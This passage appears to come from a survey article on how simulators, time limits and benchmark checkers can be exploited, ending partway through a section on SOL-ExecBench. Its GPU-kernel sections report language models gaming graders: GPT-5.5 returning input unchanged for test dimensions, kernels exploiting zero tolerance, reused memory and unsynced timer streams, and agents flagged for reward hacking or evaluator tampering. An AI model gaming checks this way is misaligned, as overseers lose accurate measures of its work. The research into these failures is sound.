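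Most of the undetected faults did little visible harm. Of 728 faulty runs across four tasks that passed both checks, 723 produced policies that scored no more than three standard deviations below normal. A misreported time limit may do little damage when it lowers the value of all states by similar amounts, because the ranking of actions then stays the same. Gou and Lu caution that faults might do more harm in harder tasks, such as those with rare rewards or long horizons, and Pardo and colleagues' Hopper results show that the damage can be large.

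Gou and Lu also collected faults from software in use. In one mode, Gymnasium 1.3's statistics omitted the first reward and one step from every episode after the first in each environment. In a test, it logged a return of 14 and a length of 4 for episodes that should have had 15 and 5. Version 1.4 fixed this. With a wrapper for SMACv2, a newer version of the StarCraft benchmark, training included filler steps recorded for agents that had already died. These are bugs rather than conventions, but they occur at the same point, in the code that determines what to record once an episode or an agent has ended.

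### Memorised actions in a deterministic emulator

A policy can also depend on the environment repeating itself exactly. The Arcade Learning Environment runs games written for the Atari 2600, a console with no source of random numbers. Almost every game starts in the same state each time, and the same sequence of actions always leads to the same outcome. An agent can therefore do well by memorising a sequence of actions, without using the screen image.

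Machado and colleagues tested this with an algorithm called the Brute. It keeps a tree of the action sequences it has tried, repeats the best one so far and occasionally inserts a random action to look for a better sequence. In earlier work under a different protocol, the Brute had outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

Their remedy, called sticky actions, makes the emulator ignore the agent's choice at each step with probability 0.25 and repeat the previous action instead. A sequence of 20 actions, each different from the one before, then has only a 0.3% chance of running as written. An agent that watches the screen can correct for the change, but a memorised sequence cannot. The table compares the Brute with DQN, a neural network that learns from screen images, after 50 million frames of play:

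| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

On Asterix and Space Invaders, the Brute scored well above DQN when the games were deterministic. With sticky actions, DQN's scores barely changed, but the Brute's fell below them.

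Other kinds of randomness work less well than sticky actions. Many researchers had varied the start of each game, for example by making the agent wait for a random number of frames. Everything after the start remains deterministic, so methods like the Brute still perform well, and in Freeway the initial wait has no effect. Replacing some actions with random ones breaks memorised sequences but can also ruin a good policy. In Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid, one wrong action can mean jumping off the edge. With sticky actions, the agent can avoid this by releasing the button early, so that the movement has probably stopped by the time it lands near the edge.

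Determinism remains easy to exploit where nobody has added randomness. *Frog Soup* (2025) describes a search program for the game Frogger that copied the emulator at every frame and tried each of the five actions. In 90 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer, it found a sequence of 35 steps that crossed the road and got two rows across the river. The paper uses the search to measure how complex a winning sequence has to be, and notes that sticky actions badly weaken this approach. Robotics researchers similarly randomise a simulator's physics so that policies don't rely on its exact behaviour.

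### Cut-off responses in language model training

Training language models has brought back the problem of time limits. Software caps the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in each response, and often the number of turns an agent may take. Many current methods do not learn a value function, so they cannot bootstrap when an attempt reaches a limit. They must score the unfinished attempt by convention or leave it out.

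The simplest convention gives a response zero reward if it is cut off at the token limit, because a checker finds no final answer. *PAEC* (2026) points out that this may discourage long responses, even when the reasoning so far was useful. At the start of training, a limit of 3,072 tokens cut off about a tenth of its model's responses, and the model gradually learned to exceed the limit less often.

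A limit on response length can stop learning if it is too low. Many reinforcement learning methods for language models generate several responses to each prompt and reward each one relative to the group's average, so the model learns nothing from a group with identical scores. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run on an arithmetic puzzle where a 256-token limit cut off every response. All of them failed, and the reward stayed flat. By the third version, which had a 1,024-token limit, only about 3% of responses were cut off and the reward reached 2.96 out of roughly 3.

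The damage from a length limit can be harder to see when only responses to difficult prompts reach it. *DLER* (2025) found that many prompts earned zero reward for all 16 responses, mostly because every response was too long. The model therefore learned mainly from easier prompts with short answers. Its responses levelled off at about 2,000 tokens, although the limit was 4,000.

Giving zero to any response above a length limit is reasonable when the designer wants short answers. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) does this to make the model's reasoning more concise. The rule becomes a problem when the designer chose the limit only to save computing power and later wants the model to think for longer.

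An alternative is masking, which excludes cut-off responses from the update so the model is neither rewarded nor penalised for them. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the training method DAPO does this because a penalty would also apply to correct tokens before the cutoff. But masking also means that the model isn't discouraged from reaching the length limit. In experiments on coding models, *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) found that the more cut-off responses the researchers masked, the faster outputs grew towards the limit. Performance rose quickly, then declined. Masking only some cut-off responses, for example those without repetitive text, was more stable and gave better final results.

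The best way to handle cut-off responses may also change during training. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that masking them stabilised training when penalties would have added a lot of noise. But in the last stage of its mathematics training, penalising them gave slightly better results than masking, by 1.2 to 2.9 points on the four scores reported with a 32,000-token limit.

Researchers who train agents to fix software face the same decision when an agent runs out of turns. The DeepSWE project had found that masking these attempts made training more stable, and recommended it. *SWE-Master* (2026) later tried masking, but it made training unstable, while an adjusted reward worked well. The SWE-Master researchers suspect that their model's earlier training and their harder data explain the difference. *ScienceIDE* (2026) compromises by counting a cut-off attempt towards the group's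 average but not training the model on its tokens. If the attempt scores zero, it lowers the average, so a successful attempt in the same group earns more credit.

In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give 0 to an agent that uses all 100 turns without fixing the bug, because it made a real attempt, and −1 to an agent whose response is cut off or whose tool call is malformed. Without the −1, a length penalty would give the agent a reason to fail early. Suppose the penalty is 0.5 times the share of turns used. An agent that failed after 100 turns would score −0.5, while one whose response was cut off on turn 2 would score only −0.01. An agent that loses 1 point per step has the same reason to end the episode by stepping into a pit. Their main run had no length penalty, so the −1 made little difference there, but they kept it so that runs with and without the penalty would differ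 in only one setting.

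## Numerical shortcuts in physics simulators

Physics simulators need conventions about motion because a computer can only approximate continuous movement. A rigid-body simulator treats every object as a solid that cannot bend. Its designers must decide how often to recalculate, what counts as a collision, how fast to separate overlapping objects and how large values can get. These choices save computing time or keep the program stable, but a policy may be able to exploit them to gain speed, height or a better score.

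### Time steps and free energy

A simulator stores the position and velocity of every object and moves time forward in steps, usually a few milliseconds long. In each step it detects contacts, calculates the forces, and updates the velocities and positions.

The simplest update rule, the Euler method, assumes that velocities and forces stay constant during a step. This adds energy to anything that oscillates. For a mass on a spring with angular frequency ω, a step of length *h* changes the position from *x* to *x* + *hv* and the velocity from *v* to *v* − *h*ω²*x*. The energy per unit mass, ½(*v*² + ω²*x*²), would stay constant for an ideal spring, but each step multiplies it by exactly (1 + *h*²ω²). With 1 ms steps, a mass that oscillates once a second gains about 4% in energy each second, and the energy of one that oscillates ten times a second grows about 51-fold each second.

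Evolved creatures have exploited numerical integration errors. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms, describes Karl Sims's attempt to evolve simulated creatures that could swim. His simulator used the Euler method, which worked well for ordinary movements. Some creatures learned to twitch small body parts so quickly that the errors accumulated and drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

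Shorter time steps reduce the error but need more computation, so some simulators adjust the step length automatically. Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that used longer steps for robots with fewer cells, because it estimated that these robots were more stable. Evolution reduced the robots to a few cells. During the long steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected the contact. The force that pushed the cells out made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. The researchers raised the minimum size, increased the damping on the ground and changed the rule for step length.

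### Pushing overlapping objects apart

*Contact Reduction with Bounded Stiffness for Robust Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robot Assembly* (Vuong and Pham, 2023) describes three stages in simulating contact. The simulator detects which objects overlap, represents each area of contact by a set of points, and calculates a response that keeps the objects from passing through each other.

Some overlap between objects is inevitable if the simulator checks for contact only once per step. An object moving at 5 m/s travels 2 cm in 4 ms, so it can be 2 cm inside a wall before the simulator detects the contact. The designer must choose how fast to remove the overlap, with little physical basis for the choice because real solids do not overlap by centimetres. Removing 2 cm in one 4 ms step requires a speed of 5 m/s, enough to throw an object more than a metre into the air. Spreading the correction over 40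 ms requires only 0.5 m/s but leaves the objects overlapping for longer.

A policy that can make objects overlap may be able to use the speed at which the simulator pushes them apart. When Sims evolved creatures to jump, some knocked the corners of two body parts together in a way that triggered an error in the collision code and shot the creatures into the air. In the video game NERO, players placed walls around evolving robots to teach them to go around obstacles, but the robots learned a wiggle that carried them up the walls. Lehman and colleagues attribute both tricks to bugs, but the speed at which a simulator separates objects is often a documented setting.

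A surface can also become stiffer just because the simulator represents it with more pieces. If each contact point acts as a spring with stiffness *K*, then *N* points facing the same way have a total stiffness of *NK*. Vuong and Pham simulated a box on a slope that they had divided into small pieces, which could produce up to 512 contact points. The contact force became too large, friction increased with it, and the box stuck partway down, although a real box reached the bottom. When they limited the total stiffness, the simulated box moved almost exactly as Newton's laws predict.

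They also trained policies to insert two pins into holes with a clearance of 0.2 mm. They took three policies that had reached 100% success in simulation and tested each one 20 times on a real robot arm:

| Contact points kept in the simulator | Success on the real robot | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | – |
| 4 | 100% | 3.63 s |
| 10, with limited total stiffness | 95% | 2.87 s |

The policy trained with two contact points never succeeded on the real robot. Vuong and Pham suggest that the simulated force readings were wrong because two points could not represent the contact between pins and holes, which usually involved four. Four points worked just as well without limiting the stiffness, but limiting it let the simulator use ten points without becoming unstable. With ten points, the simulator could represent a tilted peg, and the policy learned a faster method that involved tilting.

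### A huge force recorded as zero

A limit on the size of numbers led to one of the best-known exploits. In 1997 Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design control software for the brakes on an aircraft carrier. A landing aircraft catches a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums to stop the aircraft quickly but safely. According to Lehman and colleagues, Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it almost immediately produced controllers that seemed nearly perfect, stopping even heavy bombers efficiently.

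The fault was in the simulator's calculation of the force when the aircraft's hook catches the cable; the evolutionary algorithm showed no sign of a bug. The controllers created forces too large for the computer to store, and the stored value rolled over to zero. Zero force meant no strain on the aircraft, hook, cable or pilot, so the controllers received a perfect score. On a real carrier, the same software would have applied an enormous force.

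Fixed-size integers commonly roll over like this. For example, a 16-bit counter can hold values from 0 to 65,535, and adding 1 to 65,535 gives 0. Lehman and colleagues call the fault a floating-point overflow, but standard floating-point arithmetic returns infinity when a result is too large. An infinite strain would presumably have scored terribly, so the controllers would not have benefited from it. The account also doesn't explain how an aircraft could stop without any braking force. Perhaps the simulator calculated the stopping distance separately from the strain.

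The experience led Feldt to propose using evolution to test software, and later researchers recognised this as important early work in that field.

Fixing one gap in a physical model may expose another. William Punch worked with physicists on a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search placed all the atoms at the same point, which the physicists' energy model did not forbid. After they corrected the model, the search found a solution that violated a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

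### Contact exploits in reinforcement learning

OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, which surfed on boxes and pushed ramps through walls, also exploited a floor that extended forever in early versions. Dharna and colleagues recount that the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it, so the seekers could never catch them. OpenAI's researchers enclosed the play area and added a penalty for leaving it. According to Packt Hub, a technology news site, the seekers also learned to launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

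OpenAI's blog post *Emergent tool use* acknowledges that agents quite often exploit an environment or its physics engine in unintended ways. Some exploits take a long time to appear. The accompanying paper, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), reports that box surfing appeared only after 380 million episodes, so even a long trial run could have missed it.

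A strange way of moving does not always depend on faulty physics. Simulated humanoids usually learn to walk in episodes that end when the torso drops below a set height. Dharna and colleagues report that when Batra and colleagues removed this cutoff while searching for varied ways of walking, the humanoid immediately fell over and learned to glide along on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the ground. The cutoff would have ended the episode before the humanoid could learn this. Lehman and colleagues describe a simulated six-legged robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows when asked to move without using its feet. Neither account suggests that these movements required a physics error.

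### Correct placements that the simulator undoes

Simulator errors can also make a good policy look worse than it is. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu et al., 2026) examines benchmarks in which robot arms move objects. In one episode, the policy LingBot-VA placed a can in a basket and let go. Within a single 4 ms step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 m/s, although the robot was not touching it. The can flew out, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

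A fixed threshold in the physics engine PhysX caused false contacts between objects. To find the distance between two objects, PhysX builds small triangles and handles any that are almost flat as a special case. The version in the RoboTwin benchmark applied this rule to every triangle with an area below about 1.7 cm², flat or not. Small pieces of a thin basket wall fell below the limit, so the engine reported contacts that did not exist. Between a can and the basket, the median false overlap was 21.5 mm. PhysX tried to remove it within one simulation step, which requires separating the objects at about 5.4 m/s. None of the 20 false contacts the researchers tested appeared with a much smaller threshold from a later PhysX version.

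Zhou and colleagues built a tool, SIMUGUARD, that records every physics step and flags objects that start moving suddenly at a contact. To be flagged, an object must change velocity by at least 0.35 m/s in one 4 ms step and soon travel at least 4 cm. SIMUGUARD discards cases that gravity or a push from the robot could explain. It can then replay the episode exactly, with the same robot commands, except for one changed simulator setting. For the corrected scores, it limited how fast PhysX could separate the affected object from anything it overlapped. The limit applied from 0.1 seconds before the first flagged event to 0.2 seconds after it.

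On five RoboTwin tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures contained a flagged event. When SIMUGUARD replayed these 40 with the limit, 21 succeeded. Flagged events also occurred in 19 of the original successes, and 10 of these failed when replayed with the limit. In some of the original successes, the can may have flown out of the basket and landed back in it. Applying the limit to 133 episodes without a flagged event changed no outcomes.

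The corrected success rate depends on how the researchers treat the flagged episodes. The table compares LingBot-VA with another policy, HyVLA, on the five tasks:

| Method of scoring | LingBot-VA | HyVLA |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 83.1% | 90.0% |
| Replay flagged episodes with the limit | 87.3% | 91.0% |
| Leave out flagged episodes | 98.0% | 95.6% |
| Run new episodes with the limit always on | 87.1% | 78.4% |
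| Run new episodes with the smaller threshold | 98% | 94% |

Leaving out the flagged episodes assumes that they were no harder than the others. Keeping the limit on throughout changes the task, and on one task it reduced LingBot-VA's success rate from 90% to 50%. The smaller threshold is the better repair because it removes the false contacts themselves. In a matching set of 100 episodes with the original threshold, LingBot-VA succeeded in 89 and HyVLA in 90. On 39 other tasks, changing the threshold barely affected LingBot-VA, whose successes went from 721 to 719 out of 780 episodes.

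RoboTwin's own scripted demonstrations failed in the same way. The script had the exact position of every object, but 16 of its 22 failed runs on the can task involved an ejected object, and 13 of the 22 succeeded when replayed with the limit.

The violence of the ejections also depended on how quickly the engine corrected overlaps. PhysX is designed to remove an overlap within one step, while another engine, MuJoCo, spreads the correction over several. When the researchers started a can in 300 positions inside the basket, PhysX threw it out of place in 91% of cases and MuJoCo in 5%. Making MuJoCo correct overlaps faster raised its rate to 42%.

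These errors do not count as exploits, because they usually hurt the policies. They can still mislead anyone who compares policies. With the smaller threshold, HyVLA's lead over LingBot-VA disappeared, and the new ranking of five models matched their ranking on a real robot.

SIMUGUARD's flags still need human review. On the can task, engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged clips physically implausible, but on two other benchmarks fewer than a third of the flags they checked were real errors. The audit also found objects that stuck to an open gripper on one benchmark, a problem the smaller threshold does not fix.

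### Learning from contacts in a real demonstration

Researchers can train a policy to use only contacts that occurred in reality, instead of correcting the whole engine. Kim, Saito and colleagues (2026) did this in *ConCent* for a robot that had to put a 40 mm block through a 42 mm square hole. They recorded one successful real attempt and represented the objects in the simulator as groups of small spheres. They adjusted the spheres so that the simulated block moved more like the real one when they replayed the robot's actions. They then extracted the sequence of contacts from this replay, such as gripper against block and then block against hole, and rewarded the policy for reproducing it.

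They tested the policy on the real robot, along with versions that lacked one or both parts of the method:

| Training method | Successful real insertions |
|---|---|
| Adjusted shapes and contact reward | 16 of 20 |
| Adjusted shapes, hand-designed reward | 10 of 20 |
| Original shapes, contact reward | 4 of 20 |
| Original shapes, hand-designed reward | 6 of 20 |

The contact reward helped only with the adjusted shapes, which makes sense because a sequence extracted from a poor simulation may not match the demonstration. The adjusted simulation was still far from exact, with an average position error of 9.1 mm, down from 13.1 mm, but Kim and colleagues argue that insertion depends more on the contact between block and hole than on the block's absolute position.

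The experiment covers one task, and success rates alone do not show whether the weaker policies failed by exploiting false contacts. Limiting a policy to demonstrated contacts could also prevent it from finding methods better than the demonstrator's.

Kim and colleagues also ran into a memory limit. Simulators that run many environments on one graphics processor reserve a fixed amount of space for contacts. When the researchers simulated all 512 spheres as solid objects in 512 or more parallel environments, the contacts no longer fit. The simulator dropped some, and training failed with all three random seeds. They solved this by keeping solid only the 78 spheres that had touched something in the demonstration. For the others, they subtracted reward when a sphere came too close to another object.

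### Randomised physics and its costs

Domain randomisation trains a policy in many versions of a simulator that differ in friction, mass, delay or motor strength. A policy that relies on one exact value will do badly in most of them, much as a memorised sequence of Atari moves fails with sticky actions.

This works only if the researchers vary a setting that affects the error. When Zhou and colleagues made the can ten times heavier, PhysX still threw it in 90% of cases. Giving the solver more attempts to resolve each contact also left the figure at 90%, but limiting the separation speed to 0.1 m/s reduced it to zero. Randomising the can's mass would therefore have left almost the same error in every version of the simulator.

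Too much variation makes policies overcautious. Suppose a wheeled robot travels at 2 m/s and can brake only as hard as friction allows. It needs about 0.25 m to stop if the friction coefficient is 0.8, but about 1 m if it is 0.2. A policy that must work in both cases and cannot sense the friction always has to start braking about 1 m before the stopping point.

In their position paper *Too Much of a Good Thing*, Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) write that excessive randomisation is known to make policies conservative, and that teams now prefer to measure the robot's properties more carefully. They cite a 2024 study of two-legged walking by Li and colleagues but include no experiment on this point, so the paper supports a warning about randomisation but doesn't show how much is too much.

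Careful measurement also has drawbacks. Morgenstein and colleagues point out that settings tuned for one simulator may not work in another, which can make it hard for a team to switch simulators. Realistic settings can also hinder learning. If a humanoid robot doubles in every dimension, the motor stiffness it needs grows about 16-fold, but the available torque grows only eightfold. Random actions early in training therefore reach the torque limits sooner, and the policy learns less from them.

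One proposed method trains a first policy in a simplified simulator, without delays, joint friction or torque limits. A second policy then learns to reproduce the robot's movements in a simulator that closely matches the real machine. Because only the movements carry over, a trick that depends on the first simulator's forces should fail unless the second simulator also permits it. The resulting policy ran on the physical Apollo humanoid robot without further training, but the paper reports no success rates.

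### A learned simulator with no falls in its data

Some researchers replace the physics engine with a neural network. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines one such network, the Robotic World Model, for the four-legged robot ANYmal D. The network predicts the robot's next state from its last 32 states and joint commands. Each prediction becomes part of the next input, so the network can generate whole "imagined" episodes for training a policy.

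Singh rebuilt the network, trained three versions on 200 seconds of published recordings and used each to train a walking policy. In the learned simulators, at most one of 512 imagined episodes ended in a fall. When Singh tested the same policies in a conventional MuJoCo simulation, they fell in all 80 episodes. A policy released by the system's original developers fell only once in 80 episodes of this test, so the test was not unreasonably hard.

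The recordings contained 10,000 moments of walking and no falls. The part of the network that predicts whether an episode has ended in a fall could therefore get a perfect training score by always predicting that the robot stayed up. A policy could then lean or stumble in ways that would topple a real robot and still keep earning reward in the learned simulator. The predictions also became less reliable as the policies moved further from normal walking. The states and commands in the policies' imagined episodes were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of the developers' policy.

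The missing falls are only a partial explanation. The developers had also released a trained network, which failed to predict any of the eight falls that Singh tested it on. Policies trained in it could still walk, although they fell in 37% of episodes in a later test. These policies stayed closer to the data. One was 1.9 times as far from it as the developers' policy. Another rebuilt version of the simulator, trained on the same recordings, made the opposite error for one policy and predicted a fall in every episode.

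A learned simulator's errors can't be fixed the way a designer's convention can. A researcher can find a convention in the code, change it and measure the effect. The learned network's prediction that the robot will stay up comes from the training data and depends on many weights rather than a single line of code, and retraining may change it unpredictably. In the Doom experiment, where a controller learned to stop imitation monsters from firing, the controller could also read the learned simulator's internal state, which made the simulator's errors easier to exploit.

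Learned simulators trained separately tend to make different errors, so disagreement between them can signal a mistake. Two copies of the same PhysX version would produce the same false contact, so comparing them would not expose it. A follow-up to the Robotic World Model uses five predictors and subtracts reward when they disagree. Singh found that disagreement ranked predictions by error well but greatly understated the size of the errors. Only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated estimate.

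Singh also generated a broader dataset of 6 million physics transitions, which included noisy movements and policies that fell. Policies trained in the resulting simulator still did not walk. In one case, imagined episodes shrank from 228 steps to 1. The penalty for disagreement outweighed the reward for walking, and by convention nothing after the end of an episode counts, so the policy did better by ending the episode immediately. Singh attributes part of the failure to two mistakes in training the simulator, including using only about a tenth of the data, so broader data could still help.

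More accurate predictions did not guarantee a better simulator. After longer training, the simulator built from 6 million transitions predicted the MuJoCo robot's motion more accurately than the released network at 1, 8 and 100 steps. But when Singh ran the developers' policy in it, the policy fell in 39% of imagined episodes, compared with none in the released network. Testing a simulator with a policy already known to walk can therefore expose problems that these accuracy checks miss, but it cannot show what will happen with a new policy that learns to exploit the simulator's errors.

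## Numerical checkers and GPU kernel benchmarks

Whether a numerical answer counts as correct also depends on conventions. Many AI systems now write programs that other software grades. The designers of that software have to choose which inputs to test, how much error to allow and what to time. If one of these choices lets an incomplete calculation pass, a program can score higher by doing less work.

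The best evidence comes from GPU kernels, the small programs that run calculations on graphics processors. Faster kernels make AI models cheaper to train and run, so researchers use language models to write them. KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, has 250 problems. In each one, the language model is given a reference program in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, and has to write a faster kernel that computes the same thing.

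### How a checker grades a kernel

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, describe a typical procedure:

1. Run the reference and the candidate on the same random inputs.
2. Compare the outputs value by value. If the reference gives *r* and the candidate gives *y*, accept *y* when |*y* − *r*| ≤ τ + τ|*r*|, where τ is 0.001.
3. Run the candidate three times to warm up the processor, then time ten more runs and take the average. The speed-up is the reference's time divided by the candidate's.

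Requiring identical outputs would be too strict. Floating-point arithmetic rounds after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits.

### Test inputs that are always positive

KernelBench's standard inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1. One task is to compute ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. Because the test inputs include no negative numbers, the correct output is identical to the input.

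OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged when the dimensions matched those of the test and computed ReLU properly for any other dimensions. Zhang and colleagues conclude from this design that the exploit was deliberate. The kernel's 374-fold speed-up was the largest in the benchmark. The prompt included the code that generated the inputs, so the model didn't have to discover their range by trial and error.

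The original test used only numbers between 0 and 1, which did not represent all inputs. Zhang and colleagues therefore added hidden tests that multiply the original inputs by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. On 35 of the 250 problems, at least one of seven models had written a kernel that passed the original test but failed at least one hidden test. Multiplying by −1 exposed the most failures.

Some of these failures were mistakes rather than exploits. One GPT-5.5 kernel calculated a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, a formula that loses accuracy when the two are nearly equal. Its error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs but reached 0.236 when they were tripled.

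The hidden tests use the original dimensions because programmers legitimately tune kernels to a particular size. Tests with different dimensions would also have missed the ReLU exploit, since the kernel would have switched to its correct calculation.

Two language models then reviewed the 453 kernels that passed the hidden tests and still beat PyTorch. Both flagged the same six, and Zhang and colleagues judged four of them to be real exploits. One of the four, written by Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, had to compare a table of 32,768 × 32,768 predictions with a list of targets, one for each column. It matched the targets to rows instead. The output was an average over more than a billion random entries, so both pairings gave almost the same number. Scaling or negating the inputs did not expose the error, because the predictions remained unrelated to the targets. In real use they should be related,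 and the wrong pairing would change the result.

Zhang and colleagues removed these four exploits by generating new kernels from a prompt that left out the test inputs and dimensions. But they argue elsewhere in the paper that a model needs the dimensions to write a fast kernel.

### Tolerance near zero

The comparison rule allows a larger error for larger values, but the allowance never falls below 0.001:

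| Correct value | Largest accepted error | Does an answer of 0 pass? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.101 | No |
| 1 | 0.002 | No |
| 0.01 | 0.00101 | No |
| 0.0005 | 0.0010005 | Yes |

If every correct output of a task is smaller than 0.001, a kernel that returns only zeros will pass. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 235 problems that NVIDIA drew from real AI models, guards against this by rejecting an output of all zeros unless the reference output is trivial too.

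All-zero answers also passed on three KernelBench tasks, because the correct output was always 0 rather than because of the tolerance. One of these tasks ends by replacing every positive number with 0 and then every negative number with 0. GPT-5.5 detected the constant output on all three tasks and returned zeros, for speed-ups of 34 to 235 times. These answers were right for every possible input, so no correctness test could reject them, and Zhang and colleagues dropped the tasks.

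They found these tasks by running every reference program with three random seeds on each of the four input sets and looking for outputs that never changed. When they used only the original inputs, they flagged more tasks, mostly deep networks with untrained weights. A stored constant could pass the original test on these additional tasks, but their outputs varied on at least one of the rescaled sets.

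No tolerance is obviously right. Adding a million numbers in a different order typically produces a relative error of about 0.0001, and a chain of such operations can produce several times more. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 0.001 over KernelBench's stricter default of 0.0001. When they tried the stricter value, GPT-5.5's pass rate on single-operation tasks fell from 99% to 83%, but its average speed rose from 0.90 to 1.25 times PyTorch's. The average rose because it covers only kernels that pass, and the stricter check mainly rejected kernels that add up many numbers, which tend to be slow.

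A loose tolerance lets wrong calculations pass. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the two reviewing models, flagged eight kernels that the other did not. Their algebra was wrong, but their outputs stayed within the tolerance on all the hidden tests. The 453 kernels therefore included more faulty ones than the four confirmed exploits.

Tolerance also determines whether a kernel can save time by using less precise numbers. Rounding a 32-bit number to the common 16-bit format changes it by at most about 0.05%, well within a tolerance of 0.001, although errors can build up over a long calculation. Lin and colleagues set most of their tolerances by running each reference repeatedly on random inputs, finding the absolute tolerance it needed and adding a 25% margin. Because some tasks do not need all 32 bits, they permit lower precision inside a kernel if the result meets the tolerance and the input and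 output formats match. Lowering precision can therefore be a legitimate optimisation on one task and an exploit on another.

### NaN and other special values

Because greater-than and less-than tests on NaN come out false, a careless checker can accept it as a correct answer. Suppose the correct answer is 2 and a kernel returns NaN. The error, |NaN − 2|, is also NaN, and the verdict depends on how the programmer wrote the check:

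| Rule | Comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reject if error > 0.001 | NaN > 0.001 is false | Accepted |
| Accept if error ≤ 0.001 | NaN ≤ 0.001 is false | Rejected |

For ordinary numbers, the two rules are equivalent. A checker that tracks the largest error has the same weakness if it updates it only when a new error is greater, because NaN is never greater.

PyTorch's comparison function rejects NaN by default, and Lin and colleagues' checker rejects any unexpected NaN or infinity. Neither benchmark reports a kernel that won by returning NaN. A checker that rejects every NaN will reject some correct outputs, because NaN is sometimes the right answer. Zhang and colleagues removed 2 of their 1,000 combinations of task and input set because the reference produced NaN, infinity or an error.

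Kernels often handle special values differently from PyTorch. For example, the maximum function in many GPU programs returns 0 when comparing 0 with NaN, while PyTorch's returns NaN. GPT-5.5, the other reviewing model, flagged 34 kernels that Claude did not, mostly over such differences. Zhang and colleagues consider these differences arguable errors rather than exploits.

One of their four confirmed exploits also seems debatable. The task was to calculate running products along rows of 32,768 numbers. GPT-5.5's kernel stopped as soon as a product reached 0 and left zeros in the rest of the row. Because 0 times any finite number is 0, the result differs from PyTorch's only if an infinity or NaN comes later in the row. But the 4.3-times speed-up depended on the test inputs, which were random numbers between 0 and 1. Their running product becomes too small for the computer to represent and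 rounds to 0 within about 150 steps, so the kernel could skip almost the whole row.

Another confirmed exploit relied on the random tests containing no vectors of zeros. The task was to scale 32 vectors to length 1, join them and scale the result to length 1 again. A kernel written by Google's Gemini 3 Flash divided the joined vector by √32 instead of computing its length, which is correct if each of the 32 vectors has length 1. But a vector of zeros cannot be scaled to length 1, and PyTorch leaves it as zeros by convention. The joined vector is then shorter than √32, so the kernel's output is wrong.

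### Answers left in memory

GPU software reuses memory to save time. When a program releases a block of memory, the next request for a similar amount may receive the same block with its old contents still inside. This is normally harmless, because a correct program overwrites everything it was asked to fill.

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) found in *Kevin* that this convention undermined KernelBench's checker. The checker's designers had in effect assumed that a new block of memory contained nothing useful. But the checker ran the reference immediately before the candidate, so the candidate's output could occupy the memory that had just held the correct answer. A kernel that calculated only part of the output would then leave the rest of the correct answer in place and pass.

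The flaw was serious because Baronio and colleagues were using these tasks for reinforcement learning. A kernel that passed the correctness check earned 0.3 plus its speed-up. A complete kernel that matched PyTorch's speed would score 1.3, while one that computed a tenth of the output in a tenth of the time would score 10.3. They fixed the problem by running the candidate before the reference. The paper does not report how many kernels had benefited from the flaw.

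### What the timer counts

A speed-up also depends on how fast the reference runs. By default, PyTorch multiplies 32-bit matrices at full precision, but one line of code lets it use TF32, a much faster and slightly less precise mode on recent NVIDIA processors. KernelBench timed the reference with TF32 off, so a kernel could appear to beat PyTorch just by using TF32.

Zhang and colleagues turned TF32 on for the PyTorch reference and added their hidden tests, which together cut the average speed of GPT-5.5's kernels from 1.43 to 0.88 times PyTorch's. Overall, the default of leaving TF32 off had inflated the scores more than the shortcuts had. On problems that combine several operations, the new baseline alone cut the figure from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests then cut it to 0.85. On single operations, the hidden tests cut it from 1.37 to 1.17, and the new baseline then cut it to 0.90.

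Small test inputs also distort timings, because starting a kernel takes a fixed amount of time, which can make up much of the total when there is little to calculate. Baronio and colleagues enlarged the inputs of the affected tasks so that the timer would mostly measure the calculation.

A timer can also miss work. A GPU can process several queues of instructions, called streams, and KernelBench-style timers record events on one of them. Some kernels in Lin and colleagues' experiments ran on another stream, so the timer did not count their work. In a more complicated case, a program recorded a sequence of GPU operations to replay later. The calculation ran during the recording and produced the right answer for the correctness check, but the recording was empty, so the timed replays did nothing and finished almost instantly. The fault arose because one software library did not specify which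 stream another should use, so a programmer could cause it by accident.

Timing the same calculation repeatedly creates another loophole, because a program can store its first answer and return it in later runs. Lin and colleagues' checker copies the inputs to new memory addresses before each run, so a program cannot use the address to look up a stored answer. It also tests correctness on several sets of random inputs.

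### Conventions and tampering in SOL-ExecBench

Lin and colleagues ran their own AI agents on the benchmark and flagged 589 submissions, or 14.5%, for reward hacking. The last column of this table separates the methods that relied on a convention from those that altered the evaluator:

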